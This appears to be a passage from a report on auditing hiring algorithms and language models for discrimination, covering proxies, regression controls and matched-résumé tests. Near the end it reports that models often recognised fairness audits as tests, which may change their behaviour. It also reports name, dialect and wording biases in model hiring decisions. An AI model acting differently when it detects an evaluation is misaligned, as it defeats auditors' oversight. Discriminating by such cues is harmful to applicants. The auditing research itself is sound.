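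The automated methods often use group membership during training but leave it out of the finished model's inputs, in the hope of avoiding a disparate-treatment claim. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses 2,000 artificial hiring records to show how this can go wrong. Past hiring decisions in these records depended only on years of experience. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The records also included hair length, which had no effect on hiring but was greater on average for women.

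An ordinary model trained on these records used experience and reproduced the gap. The model trained for parity nearly closed it by giving weight to hair length. Training the model to pass the test thus introduced a proxy, though the original decisions had none. Some short-haired women lost offers they would otherwise have received, and some long-haired men gained them.

Suppose a developer wants to recommend a fixed share of each group with as few mistakes as possible. The best method is to rank people within each group by predicted performance and take the top of each list, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that a model without access to group membership can at best equal this. If its other inputs reveal the group perfectly, it can do so by inferring the group and applying the separate cut-offs indirectly. If they reveal it only partly, the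 model has to favour people whose inputs resemble those of the group it needs to select more often. Developers therefore have a reason to add inputs that predict group membership but not job performance.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic example from university admissions. A model trained for parity between men and women could favour applicants to fields that have historically attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, and mark down applicants to machine learning. This would hurt women applying in machine learning and discourage others from applying.

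Equalising error rates instead of selection rates does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) used a modified version of the hair-length data and applied constraints on overall errors, false positives and false negatives. It reports that leading methods for preventing discrimination introduced it into a model trained on fair decisions.

These examples were constructed to make the effect easy to see, so they do not show how often it happens in commercial hiring models. The loss of accuracy may also be small, as Raghavan and Kim acknowledge. But an auditor who finds a ratio close to 1 should ask whether the developer trained the model to achieve it and, if so, which inputs gained weight as a result.

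### Adding measures of accuracy

Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates in audits and add three measures, all of which require labels. An auditor looking back at real applicants lacks labels for the people the employer rejected, but a developer has them for everyone in the training data.

- **Predictive validity** is how well the model predicts the label. For a model that recommends or rejects people, the developer would report the share of recommended people who are qualified (precision) and the share of qualified people whom it recommends (recall), using the cut-off the employer will really use. Rankings need their own measures.
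- **Differential validity** is the difference in those figures between groups. In the example where the model misses a fifth of group B's qualified applicants, recall is 100% for group A and 80% for group B. If the model picks group B at random, recall drops to 40% and precision to 50%.
- **Subgroup calibration** checks whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. If 60% of group A's employees with a score of 70 do well, about 60% of group B's should too.

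These measures would catch the random model and the unequal errors, both of which pass a test based on selection rates. They would also discourage vendors from dropping a good packing test just to improve the ratio. Henry Chambers, reviewing the proposal in Jotwell (2024), called the present approach "a lose-lose situation" because a model built to avoid adverse impact may still discriminate and may not help the employer choose better people.

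All three are weak because they treat the labels as correct. In the biased-supervisor example from the discussion of proxies, a model that knows only distance predicts a 57% chance of a good rating for every nearby employee. Among those employees, 62% of group A and 38% of group B actually have good ratings. The model would therefore look too generous to group B in a calibration check, when the supervisors are too harsh on them.

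Raghavan and Kim recognise this and suggest looking for differential prediction, which occurs when the best model for one group differs sharply from the best model for another. The biased ratings would produce it, since employees who live equally far away get different ratings depending on their group. That gap might come from prejudice or from a real difference in performance that the inputs do not capture, and no one can tell which from a statistical check. Partly for this reason, they want developers to document where their labels came from, and they oppose granting a model legal immunity for passing an audit.

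### Why selection rates are still worth testing

Selection rates do not depend on labels, so prejudiced supervisors cannot distort them. The test would still show that the employer with biased ratings recommends fewer people from group B, and the employer would have to explain the gap. An auditor who relied only on accuracy measures might approve the same model.

The test also works without access to the model. Galdón-Clavell could measure shortlisting rates in Barcelona even though the agency using TalentClue did not know its ranking method. An applicant who sues will rarely have the code either, at least at first. Because the auditor does not need a theory of what causes a disparity, a selection-rate test can detect a proxy that nobody has thought of, including a combination of inputs with no obvious meaning.

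Testing a model's inputs directly requires more than a selection-rate test does. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose examining each input to prevent a model from systematically penalising people who are qualified on a legitimate target characteristic. This requires someone to obtain the inputs and decide what the legitimate target is. Controlled regressions have similar requirements. It is reasonable to ask this of an employer whose model has failed a selection-rate test, but it would be expensive to ask it of every employer at the outset.

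A passed or failed test can change how likely it is that a model relies on a proxy, but it can't prove whether the model does. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 hiring models rely heavily on a proxy, and that 18 of those 30 fail a selection-rate test, as do 14 of the other 70. A model that fails then has a 56% chance (18 in 32) of relying heavily on a proxy, up from 30% before the test. A model that passes has an 18% chance (12 in 68). An auditor who examined only the models that failed would miss 12 of the 30 that rely heavily on a proxy. Nobody knows the true figures, and training models to pass the test probably makes a pass less reassuring than in this example.

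## Finding proxies among a model's inputs

An auditor who has the model, its inputs and each applicant's group membership can look for a proxy directly. The auditor first measures how well each input predicts group membership, and then how much the model's output depends on that input, because an input that doesn't affect the output does no harm even if it predicts group membership well. Finally, the auditor checks whether several inputs together predict group membership better than any of them does alone.

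### How much each input reveals

The simplest measure is correlation, which is 0 when two things have no straight-line relationship and 1 (or −1) when the relationship is perfect. For the invented employer, the correlation between living far away and belonging to group B is 0.53.

Mutual information also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the group. The uncertainty about an applicant's group is initially 0.92 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and learning the distance reduces it by 0.20 bits.

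An auditor can also use the input to predict the group and score the predictions by their AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random member of group B ranks above a random member of group A, with ties counting as half. Distance has an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

All of these measures average over every applicant, so they can miss an input that reveals a lot about a few people. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 applicants attended a particular college, and 14 of the 15 belong to group B. Attending the college has a correlation of only 0.13 with group B, and its AUC is 0.51, barely better than guessing. But an applicant who lists that college is 93% likely to belong to group B, and a model could learn to reject everyone who went there.

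### Sharma's test for revealing values

Sharma designed a test for this problem. The auditor divides an input into regions. For a category such as college, each value is a region, and for a number such as age, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people. The auditor then finds the region where the group's share is highest and compares that share with a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

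Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the required strength of evidence (unrelated to group B). The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a value is ten times as common among members of a group as among everyone else, learning that an applicant has it multiplies the odds of membership by ten, so its strength of evidence is 10.

The threshold has to vary with group size because a fixed share would be much harder for small groups to reach. If the auditor flagged any region where a group made up at least 95% of the people, the required strength of evidence would be 19 for a group that is half the population, but about 614 for a group that is 3% of it. Fixing the strength at 19 gives thresholds of 95% for the larger group and about 37% for the smaller one.

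Group B makes up a third of the invented employer's applicants, so group B's threshold at a strength of 19 is 90.5%. Of the 300 distant applicants, 250 (83%) belong to group B, which implies a strength of 10, so distance passes. The college has an implied strength of 28 and fails.

But the result for the college is based on only 15 people. The test picks out the highest share among many regions, so it also tends to pick out flukes, especially in small regions, and finding small pockets reliably takes a lot of data. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with the low end of the range of plausible shares. For the college, that is about 77%, which implies a strength of less than 7, and the college also passes.

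Sharma lets each organisation set the required strength, which is a weakness if the organisation wants to keep its inputs. The test also ignores how many people a region contains. Distance could account for the invented employer's entire gap and still pass at 19, while a flagged college with a few dozen applicants might hardly affect the gap. The test is best used alongside the averages to find inputs to investigate.

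#### How it performed

Sharma first tried the test on artificial data about 10,000 people, 20% of them in the group. The group's share rose steadily across one input and jumped within a single tenth of the population in another. The third was a yes-or-no input that was true for 1% of people. Each input had a true strength of 19, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.83.

| Link between input and group | Sharma's measure | Correlation | AUC |
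|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Jump in one tenth | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare yes-or-no value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Correlation and AUC barely detect the jump, while Sharma's measure is similar for all three inputs. But the averages are all slightly below the threshold, so an input exactly at the required strength would probably pass more than half the time.

In the US census records described earlier, the test flagged the values "husband" and "wife" as revealing sex, as expected. It also flagged work in private households, because 94% of the 242 people in that occupation were women, even though the occupation's correlation with sex was only 0.09. Being married to a civilian had a correlation of 0.43 but an implied strength of just 3.8, because many women were married too. The test flagged no value as revealing that someone was white, because white people made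 up 85.5% of the records, which put their threshold at 99.1%. An auditor should therefore run the test for every group, not just the largest.

Inferred group labels make groups look less concentrated than they are. Suppose half the population belongs to a group, and an inference method assigns every member a 0.9 probability of belonging and everyone else 0.1. A region where the group's true share is 95% will then appear to have a share of 86%, and a proxy will pass the test. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to compensate, using a sample of people whose groups are known. This correction fails if the input being tested was also used to infer the labels, as a zip code is when an auditor infers race from surname and address.

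#### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Sharma proposes changing an input that has been identified as a proxy, rather than deleting it as organisations usually do. For example, if a lender finds that a very long credit history reveals a borrower's age, it could cap the recorded length and still use it to help predict repayment.

The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction to the flagged input from a person's other inputs. Training rewards corrections that spread the group more evenly across the flagged input's values and penalises large corrections. Training requires group data, but using the finished adjuster does not.

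Sharma tested this on 2018 census survey data from California, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to be in the census category "some other race", with an implied strength of about 3.2. This was enough to flag education at a required strength of 3, but not at 19. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version reduced the implied strength to 1.45 and kept about three-quarters of the AUC gain from including education. Adding enough random noise to reduce the strength to 1.83 eliminated that gain.

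The adjuster calculates its correction from inputs that the final model also receives, so a flexible enough model could reverse the correction and recover the original input. Some of the preserved accuracy may come from this, and Sharma's test would not detect it because it examines one input at a time. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patents pending on the methods, so it stands to gain if lenders keep inputs they would otherwise delete.

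### How much the model relies on an input

To measure an input's influence, the auditor changes it and observes how the decisions change. One way is to shuffle the input, such as by giving each applicant the distance of another applicant picked at random. This would change about 7% of the invented employer's decisions and bring the two groups' selection rates to about 37% and 36%, reducing the gap from ten points to less than one. Another way is to give everyone the same value. If the auditor recorded all the applicants as living nearby, the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.97.

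These changes show how much the existing model relies on distance. To find out how a model trained without distance would behave, an auditor has to delete that input and retrain, and the result can be quite different. Suppose the vendor had also included travel time by bus, which gives almost the same information, and training had split the penalty evenly between the two inputs. Shuffling distance would remove only half the penalty. Deleting distance and retraining would move the whole penalty to travel time, and the gap would hardly change.

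An auditor who tested these inputs separately might conclude that neither mattered much. Shuffling related inputs together, with both values taken from the same person, works better. It also avoids creating impossible applicants, such as someone who lives two miles away and travels for 90 minutes.

### Combinations of inputs

Testing inputs one at a time also misses combinations such as the school and graduation year in the earlier example. The number of combinations grows very quickly as inputs are added, so an auditor needs a way to search them.

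Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, describe a way to find proxies in models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They count any partial sum as a possible proxy, including sums that keep only a fraction of some terms. They measure a partial sum's association with the group by the square of the correlation between the two. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the full score, which reflects how much the score would change if the auditor swapped in another person's value for the partial sum. Their algorithm looks for the most influential partial sum whose association is above a chosen level. It took less than a second on their data.

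They tried this on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. They left out direct measures of race and looked for proxies for the difference between the black and white percentages of each community's population. The strongest association for any single input was 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

Another partial sum had an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the final score. Its variance could be larger than the score's because other inputs cancelled most of it, much as the credit for warehouse experience cancelled the distance penalty in the offsetting model. Yeom and colleagues also checked whether a single input was responsible for the proxies. Setting any one aside made little difference because related inputs could replace it.

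The researchers found much weaker proxies in Chicago. The city's police used a score to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and the researchers built an approximate copy of it from the records of 290,085 people. Every partial sum whose association with race was above 0.04 had an influence below 0.05. Gang membership explained much of the association they found, so the next question is how the police decide who is in a gang. The community data probably overstate how strong proxies are in hiring, because town averages tend to be more closely correlated than facts about individuals.

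For other kinds of model, the auditor can train a second model to predict group membership from all the inputs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for several public data sets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Their AUC was 0.93 for predicting sex from census records, but only 0.69 for predicting race from records of criminal defendants. A high AUC means the inputs contain enough information for a model to predict group membership. The auditor can then shuffle the most revealing inputs as a block to find out whether the hiring model uses that information.

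Sonna and Grastien start from individual decisions instead. They look for a set of facts about a person, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the same decision for anyone who shares them. In their example, a model approves a male loan applicant named Yahya. The facts that guarantee his approval concern his age, his savings and the length of his last loan, along with his being single and borrowing to buy a car. His sex isn't among them, but the explanation fits only men because the German data include no single women borrowing for a car.

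The method would show a rejected applicant which combination of inputs led to the decision, which a group average can't do. But one decision can have several explanations, and Sonna and Grastien count it as biased only if all of them depend on the group, directly or through a proxy. They also treat it as a fixed rule that no single women borrow for cars, though this could be a coincidence in one data set.

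### Controlling for other factors

Experts in discrimination cases often use regression to test whether a gap remains between people who are alike in other ways. The result depends heavily on which other factors they include.

Leaving out a legitimate factor can make a gap look like discrimination, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In the skills-test model, suppose 600 people in group A and 225 in group B pack quickly, and the model recommends two-thirds of the quick packers in each group and nobody else. That is 400 people from group A and 150 from group B, the same as before. There is no gap among quick packers, but an auditor without the packing scores would find a ten-point gap that nothing else in the records explained.

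Controlling for a proxy causes the opposite problem, included-variable bias. The distance model treats the two groups almost identically at any given distance, so a regression that controls for distance shrinks the gap from ten points to about one. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use group membership itself, but it doesn't show whether the penalty for distance is justified. The employer's expert could still present it as proof that the model treats the groups equally. The documentation for *rar*, a software package that addresses this problem, gives a job applicant's height as another example. Controlling for height could hide a difference in how an employer treats men and women.

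*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, uses a simplified version of *Griggs* to show how controlling for a proxy can hide a disparity. Half the employees are black and half are white. Only those with a high-school diploma can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience. Diplomas are held by 70% of white employees and 30% of black employees, and half of the diploma holders in each group are promoted, so the promotion rates are 35% and 15%. A regression that controls for experience shows the 20-point gap. If it also controls for diplomas, the gap disappears, and the regression fails to detect the effect of the diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court condemned.

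#### Risk-adjusted regression

Leaving out every input that might be a proxy would bring back omitted-variable bias, since many of them also carry legitimate information. An earlier version of the same work, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, proposed a way around this, called risk-adjusted regression:

1. Use all the available information, including group membership, to estimate each person's chance of the outcome that matters, such as doing the job well.
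2. Compare the groups' selection rates, controlling only for that estimate.
3. Check how far the result would change if some important factor was missing from the data.

Each input then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. The results for the distance model depend on why distance is related to performance ratings:

| Why distance is in the model | Gap before controls | Gap controlling for distance | Gap controlling for predicted rating |
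|---|---|---|---|
| It predicted ratings at another site, but not here | 10 points | About 1 point | 10 points |
| Long commutes lower ratings in both groups | 10 points | About 1 point | About 1 point |
| Supervisors underrate group B | 10 points | About 1 point | No comparison possible |

If distance is unrelated to ratings at this site, everyone has the same predicted rating, and the whole gap is unexplained. If long commutes lower everyone's ratings, the predictions differ by distance and account for nearly all of the gap. An ordinary regression can't distinguish these two cases.

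The method fails with the biased supervisors. Their ratings depend on an employee's group and not on distance, so everyone in group A gets one prediction and everyone in group B gets a lower one. No one in group A can then be compared with someone in group B who has the same prediction. A careless analyst might attribute the gap to a difference in quality, when the groups differed only in how supervisors treated them.

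Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Before any controls, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to 1.2.

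Controlling only for the estimated chance that the person had a weapon raised it to about 2. Stopped white people were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people), so on this measure officers should have frisked them more often. The ordinary regression had controlled for things like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races, though they barely predicted weapons.

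The researchers also created artificial data in which race did not directly affect frisks, but officers responded to factors unrelated to weapons. The ordinary regression showed almost no disparity, while theirs gave estimates very close to the true figures of 1.6 for black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. In the real data, some disparity would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

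This is persuasive evidence about included-variable bias, but frisks suit the method unusually well. Police have a clear reason for a frisk and either find a weapon or don't, whereas employers want several things from an employee and often measure them through a supervisor's opinion. In both settings the analyst knows the outcome only for people who were selected, and has to assume that unselected people with the same recorded facts would have had similar outcomes. If managers hired people partly because of an impressive interview that nobody recorded, the estimates for rejected applicants would probably be too high.

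Checking whether the people selected from each group did equally well afterwards can mislead, though it may seem simpler. Group B's recruits may perform better even if the employer didn't hold them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues give an example from lending. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to all applicants, yet its black borrowers repay more often.

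### How much proxies matter

Ceccon and colleagues compared proxies with two other commonly suspected sources of unfairness: too few people from a disadvantaged group in the training data, and labels biased against that group. They used seven data sets, two of them made up of medical images. They introduced controlled flaws into the training data, left the test data unchanged, and compared the groups' recall, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identified.

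Removing people from the disadvantaged group had surprisingly little effect. Even when the researchers removed all of them, the recall gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of eight comparisons. Biased labels did far more damage. The researchers changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, as a prejudiced supervisor might. Six of the comparisons are below, in order of how well the inputs revealed the group:

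| Data and group | AUC for predicting group | Recall gap, original labels | One-fifth changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Crime in communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Criminal defendants, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
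| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Biased labels opened a wide gap in the data sets whose inputs clearly revealed the group, while the change in the others was small and not statistically significant. This pattern is only suggestive because the data sets differ in many other ways. But as the researchers removed the most revealing inputs one by one from two of the data sets, the effect of the biased labels shrank.

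At the invented employer with biased supervisors, deleting the group field shrank the difference in predicted ratings from 24 points to about 7, and the remaining difference came from distance. A model with neither input predicts 54% for everybody, because its inputs don't indicate whose ratings were unfair. The labels are equally biased in all three cases, but without the group field, the model needs a proxy to apply that bias to the group that was rated unfairly.

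None of the data sets records hiring decisions, and changing a fixed share of labels is a simplified model of real prejudice. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who finds a strong proxy should examine the labels next, and that adding more people from a group to the training data may do little good if their ratings are unfair.

### What deleting an input does

Deletion works best when one input carries most of the information about the group. Ceccon and colleagues compared married and unmarried people in the census income data, and the gaps in recall and selection rates fell sharply when they removed the most revealing input. Doing the same in the employment data made little difference because the proxies there were weak. Deletion would probably fail in the crime data that Yeom and colleagues studied, because many other inputs could serve as proxies instead. The auditor therefore has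 to retrain the model and repeat the tests after deleting an input.

The usual objection to deleting an input is that it makes the model less accurate. Deleting education from Sharma's income model reduced accuracy only slightly, but even a small loss could be expensive for a company that makes millions of decisions.

Deleting distance would reduce the invented employer's measured accuracy by the same amount whether long commutes lowered people's performance or supervisors underrated group B, because distance predicts the ratings equally well in both cases. In the first case the employer would lose real information about who will do well, while in the second it would lose only the ability to predict the supervisors' prejudice. To tell which case applies, the employer needs evidence about the job itself.

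## Testing language models with matched résumés

The tests described above need a table of inputs, with a column for distance or education that the auditor can shuffle or delete. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, has no such table. An employer gives it a whole résumé and a job description and asks for a score, a yes or no, a ranking or a written recommendation. Any part of the résumé can reveal an applicant's group, including a name, pronoun, college, volunteer post or choice of words. Employers can easily remove the name, but they can't remove every sentence that hints at the applicant's background without losing much of the information about the applicant's experience.

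Language models are easier to audit than human recruiters in one respect, because an auditor can submit the same résumé thousands of times and change one detail each time. They therefore suit matched-pair tests, in which the auditor submits applications that are identical except for one cue and compares the decisions. Economists first used such tests on human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

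### Running a matched-pair test

The auditor starts with a set of base résumés. Some should be borderline, because a cue can't change the decision on a candidate the model would accept or reject regardless. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models with 20 base résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so the yes-or-no decisions revealed little about the effect of the cues. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) also includes unsuitable candidates, to check whether a cue can wrongly advance them.

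The auditor next chooses a cue, usually a name. Names also suggest class and nationality, so the auditor needs many for each group. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and a common name is often one token while a rarer name takes several. In the pool of 60 names used in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 16 of the 18 names associated with black people had more than one token, compared with 8 of the 18 associated with white people. A gap in results between these names could reflect race or how the model handles rare words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) therefore treats matching names by how they split into tokens as part of a proper experiment. As another check, auditors can include nonsense names, such as Zephyrox, that have no ethnic association.

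Asking the model which group each version suggests also helps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for four models. They identified the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison with the white versions may therefore partly measure how obvious an applicant's background is.

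Everything in the pair except the cue has to stay the same. In one side test in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), black names were on weaker applications and seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to about 0.01. Yashwant and colleagues point out that using a language model to write the variants may change how qualified the applicant appears as well as the cue.

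The auditor then submits each version several times, because many models give different answers to the same question. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 unchanged résumés seven times and identified the five with the best average scores for each job. In a typical run, about 30% of these fell outside GPT-6 Luna's top five and 18% fell outside GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or a demographic label pushed roughly similar shares out of the top five for GPT-6 Luna and smaller shares for GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor who ran each version once could easily have mistaken this instability for discrimination.

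The last step is to count the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions. If the cue makes no difference, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the first version passed, and c is the number in which only the second did. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs. The model approved only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the black-named applicant in 443, and gave both the same answer in the other 22,628. The gap in approval rates is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is 509²/1,396, or about 186. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

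### What newer models do with names

In 2024, audits often found that language models favoured white applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites one in which résumé-retrieval models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Newer models mostly show a small gap in the other direction, or none.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the US. For each posting, they wrote four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to give an applicant a phone screen.

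| Model | White minus black approval rate, percentage points | Significant after correcting for 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | No |
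| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-oss-120b | Slightly negative | No |

GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the study from before 2024, so the evidence for the older generation is limited.

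A gap of three points would break the four-fifths rule only if the model approved fewer than about 15% of the favoured group. But the average gap understates how often a name changes the result. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Its average gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the black-named applicant and 1,460 the white-named one. Some of these differences may come from sensitivity to particular names or to any small change in the text, but many individual decisions still depended on something irrelevant to the job.

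The reversal probably comes from post-training, the stage when developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on applicants for 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each applicant's race, sex and disability outright. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten comparisons of the same model before and after post-training, the advantages for women and black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. In the one model family with public training data, fewer safety examples mentioned disability than race or sex, and even fewer contained arguments for equal treatment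 of disabled people.

The most recent models show less difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Ul Haq and colleagues also found no significant effect on scores or ranks in GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, although both models' answers varied enough from run to run to hide a small effect. The same study found significant effects in JEV, a system that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text and gives almost the same answer every time, but the largest was only 0.37 points out of 100.

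#### Salaries and descriptive words

Keita and colleagues found a gap in favour of men when they asked models to estimate a salary instead of making a decision. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five older models, each acting as two kinds of recruiter, estimated what the applicant should earn. The average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions in each of the ten combinations of model and recruiter.

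Besides having different names, the male versions included words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe men and women. To separate the effect of wording from that of names, titles and pronouns, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and crossed male and female names, titles and pronouns with both kinds of wording. The male-coded words raised salaries in all eight combinations tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised salaries significantly in only four, accounting for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in those four. A model that assigns higher salaries to résumés containing "decisive" could disadvantage women even after the employer has removed every name, if women are less likely to describe themselves that way.

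### Dialect as a cue

Developers may have corrected models' responses to names but not to less obvious cues. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans positively when the text stated their race but judged writers of African American English harshly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback.

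Bias against African American English has persisted in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, whether the person in a short text was hireable. Black names raised the share of "yes" answers by about 3 percentage points on average. When the same content appeared in African American English instead of standard English, the share fell by about 31 points, and it fell in every model. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favoured black applicants.

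The dialect result is based on 15 pairs of short introductions, which Törnberg produced by systematically applying a list of grammatical features. Few people would write a formal application that way, so the gap in real hiring is probably smaller. The gap could matter more for interview transcripts or chat messages, where people use less formal language.

### How the response format can create a gap

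Chen and Xiao's results depended heavily on whether the model could call a tie. They made 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, varying the details added to the same base text to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When the models had to choose one of two applicants, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which looks like severe adverse impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent impact disappeared.

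Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of applicants, each with one from group A and one from group B. It rates the two as equal in 94 pairs, prefers group A's applicant in four and prefers group B's in two. If it has to pick one applicant from every pair, it might break the ties by favouring whoever comes first or has the fuller résumé. If this happens to favour group A in 68 of the 94 ties, group A wins 72 comparisons and group B wins 28, so group B's selection rate is 0.39 times group A's.

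Chen and Xiao found both kinds of tie-breaking. When forced to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked the first applicant. They also picked applicants with neutral additional information more often than those with any ethnic cue, including an Anglo one. The researchers reasonably concluded that the ratio of 0.39 was not good evidence of ethnic bias. But an employer that interviews only the top ten people on a ranked list also forces a choice, and applicants rejected by an arbitrary tie-break still miss out on an interview. The audit should use the employer's format and randomise the order of applicants.

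Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of the same application under names from four racial groups. The models called a tie every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Identical applications may therefore reveal more about how a model behaves in an obvious test than about how it treats real applicants.

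To get round this, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers identified these as bias tests. The researchers still found no significant racial gap, but the first applicant on the list gained an average of 0.11 places. To check that the method could detect bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

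Comparing applicants side by side may matter more for other cues. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger dialect bias when a model is given both versions together than when it rates each alone.

### Adding realistic details to the prompt

A model that passes a simple test can also fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models plain hiring prompts with instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no gap. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the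 same direction.

The effect was hard to predict. Asking these last three models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part because the newer Claude rejected nearly everyone. Deleting the mentions of diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also found that six small models gave non-white candidates lower scores when the job posting used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

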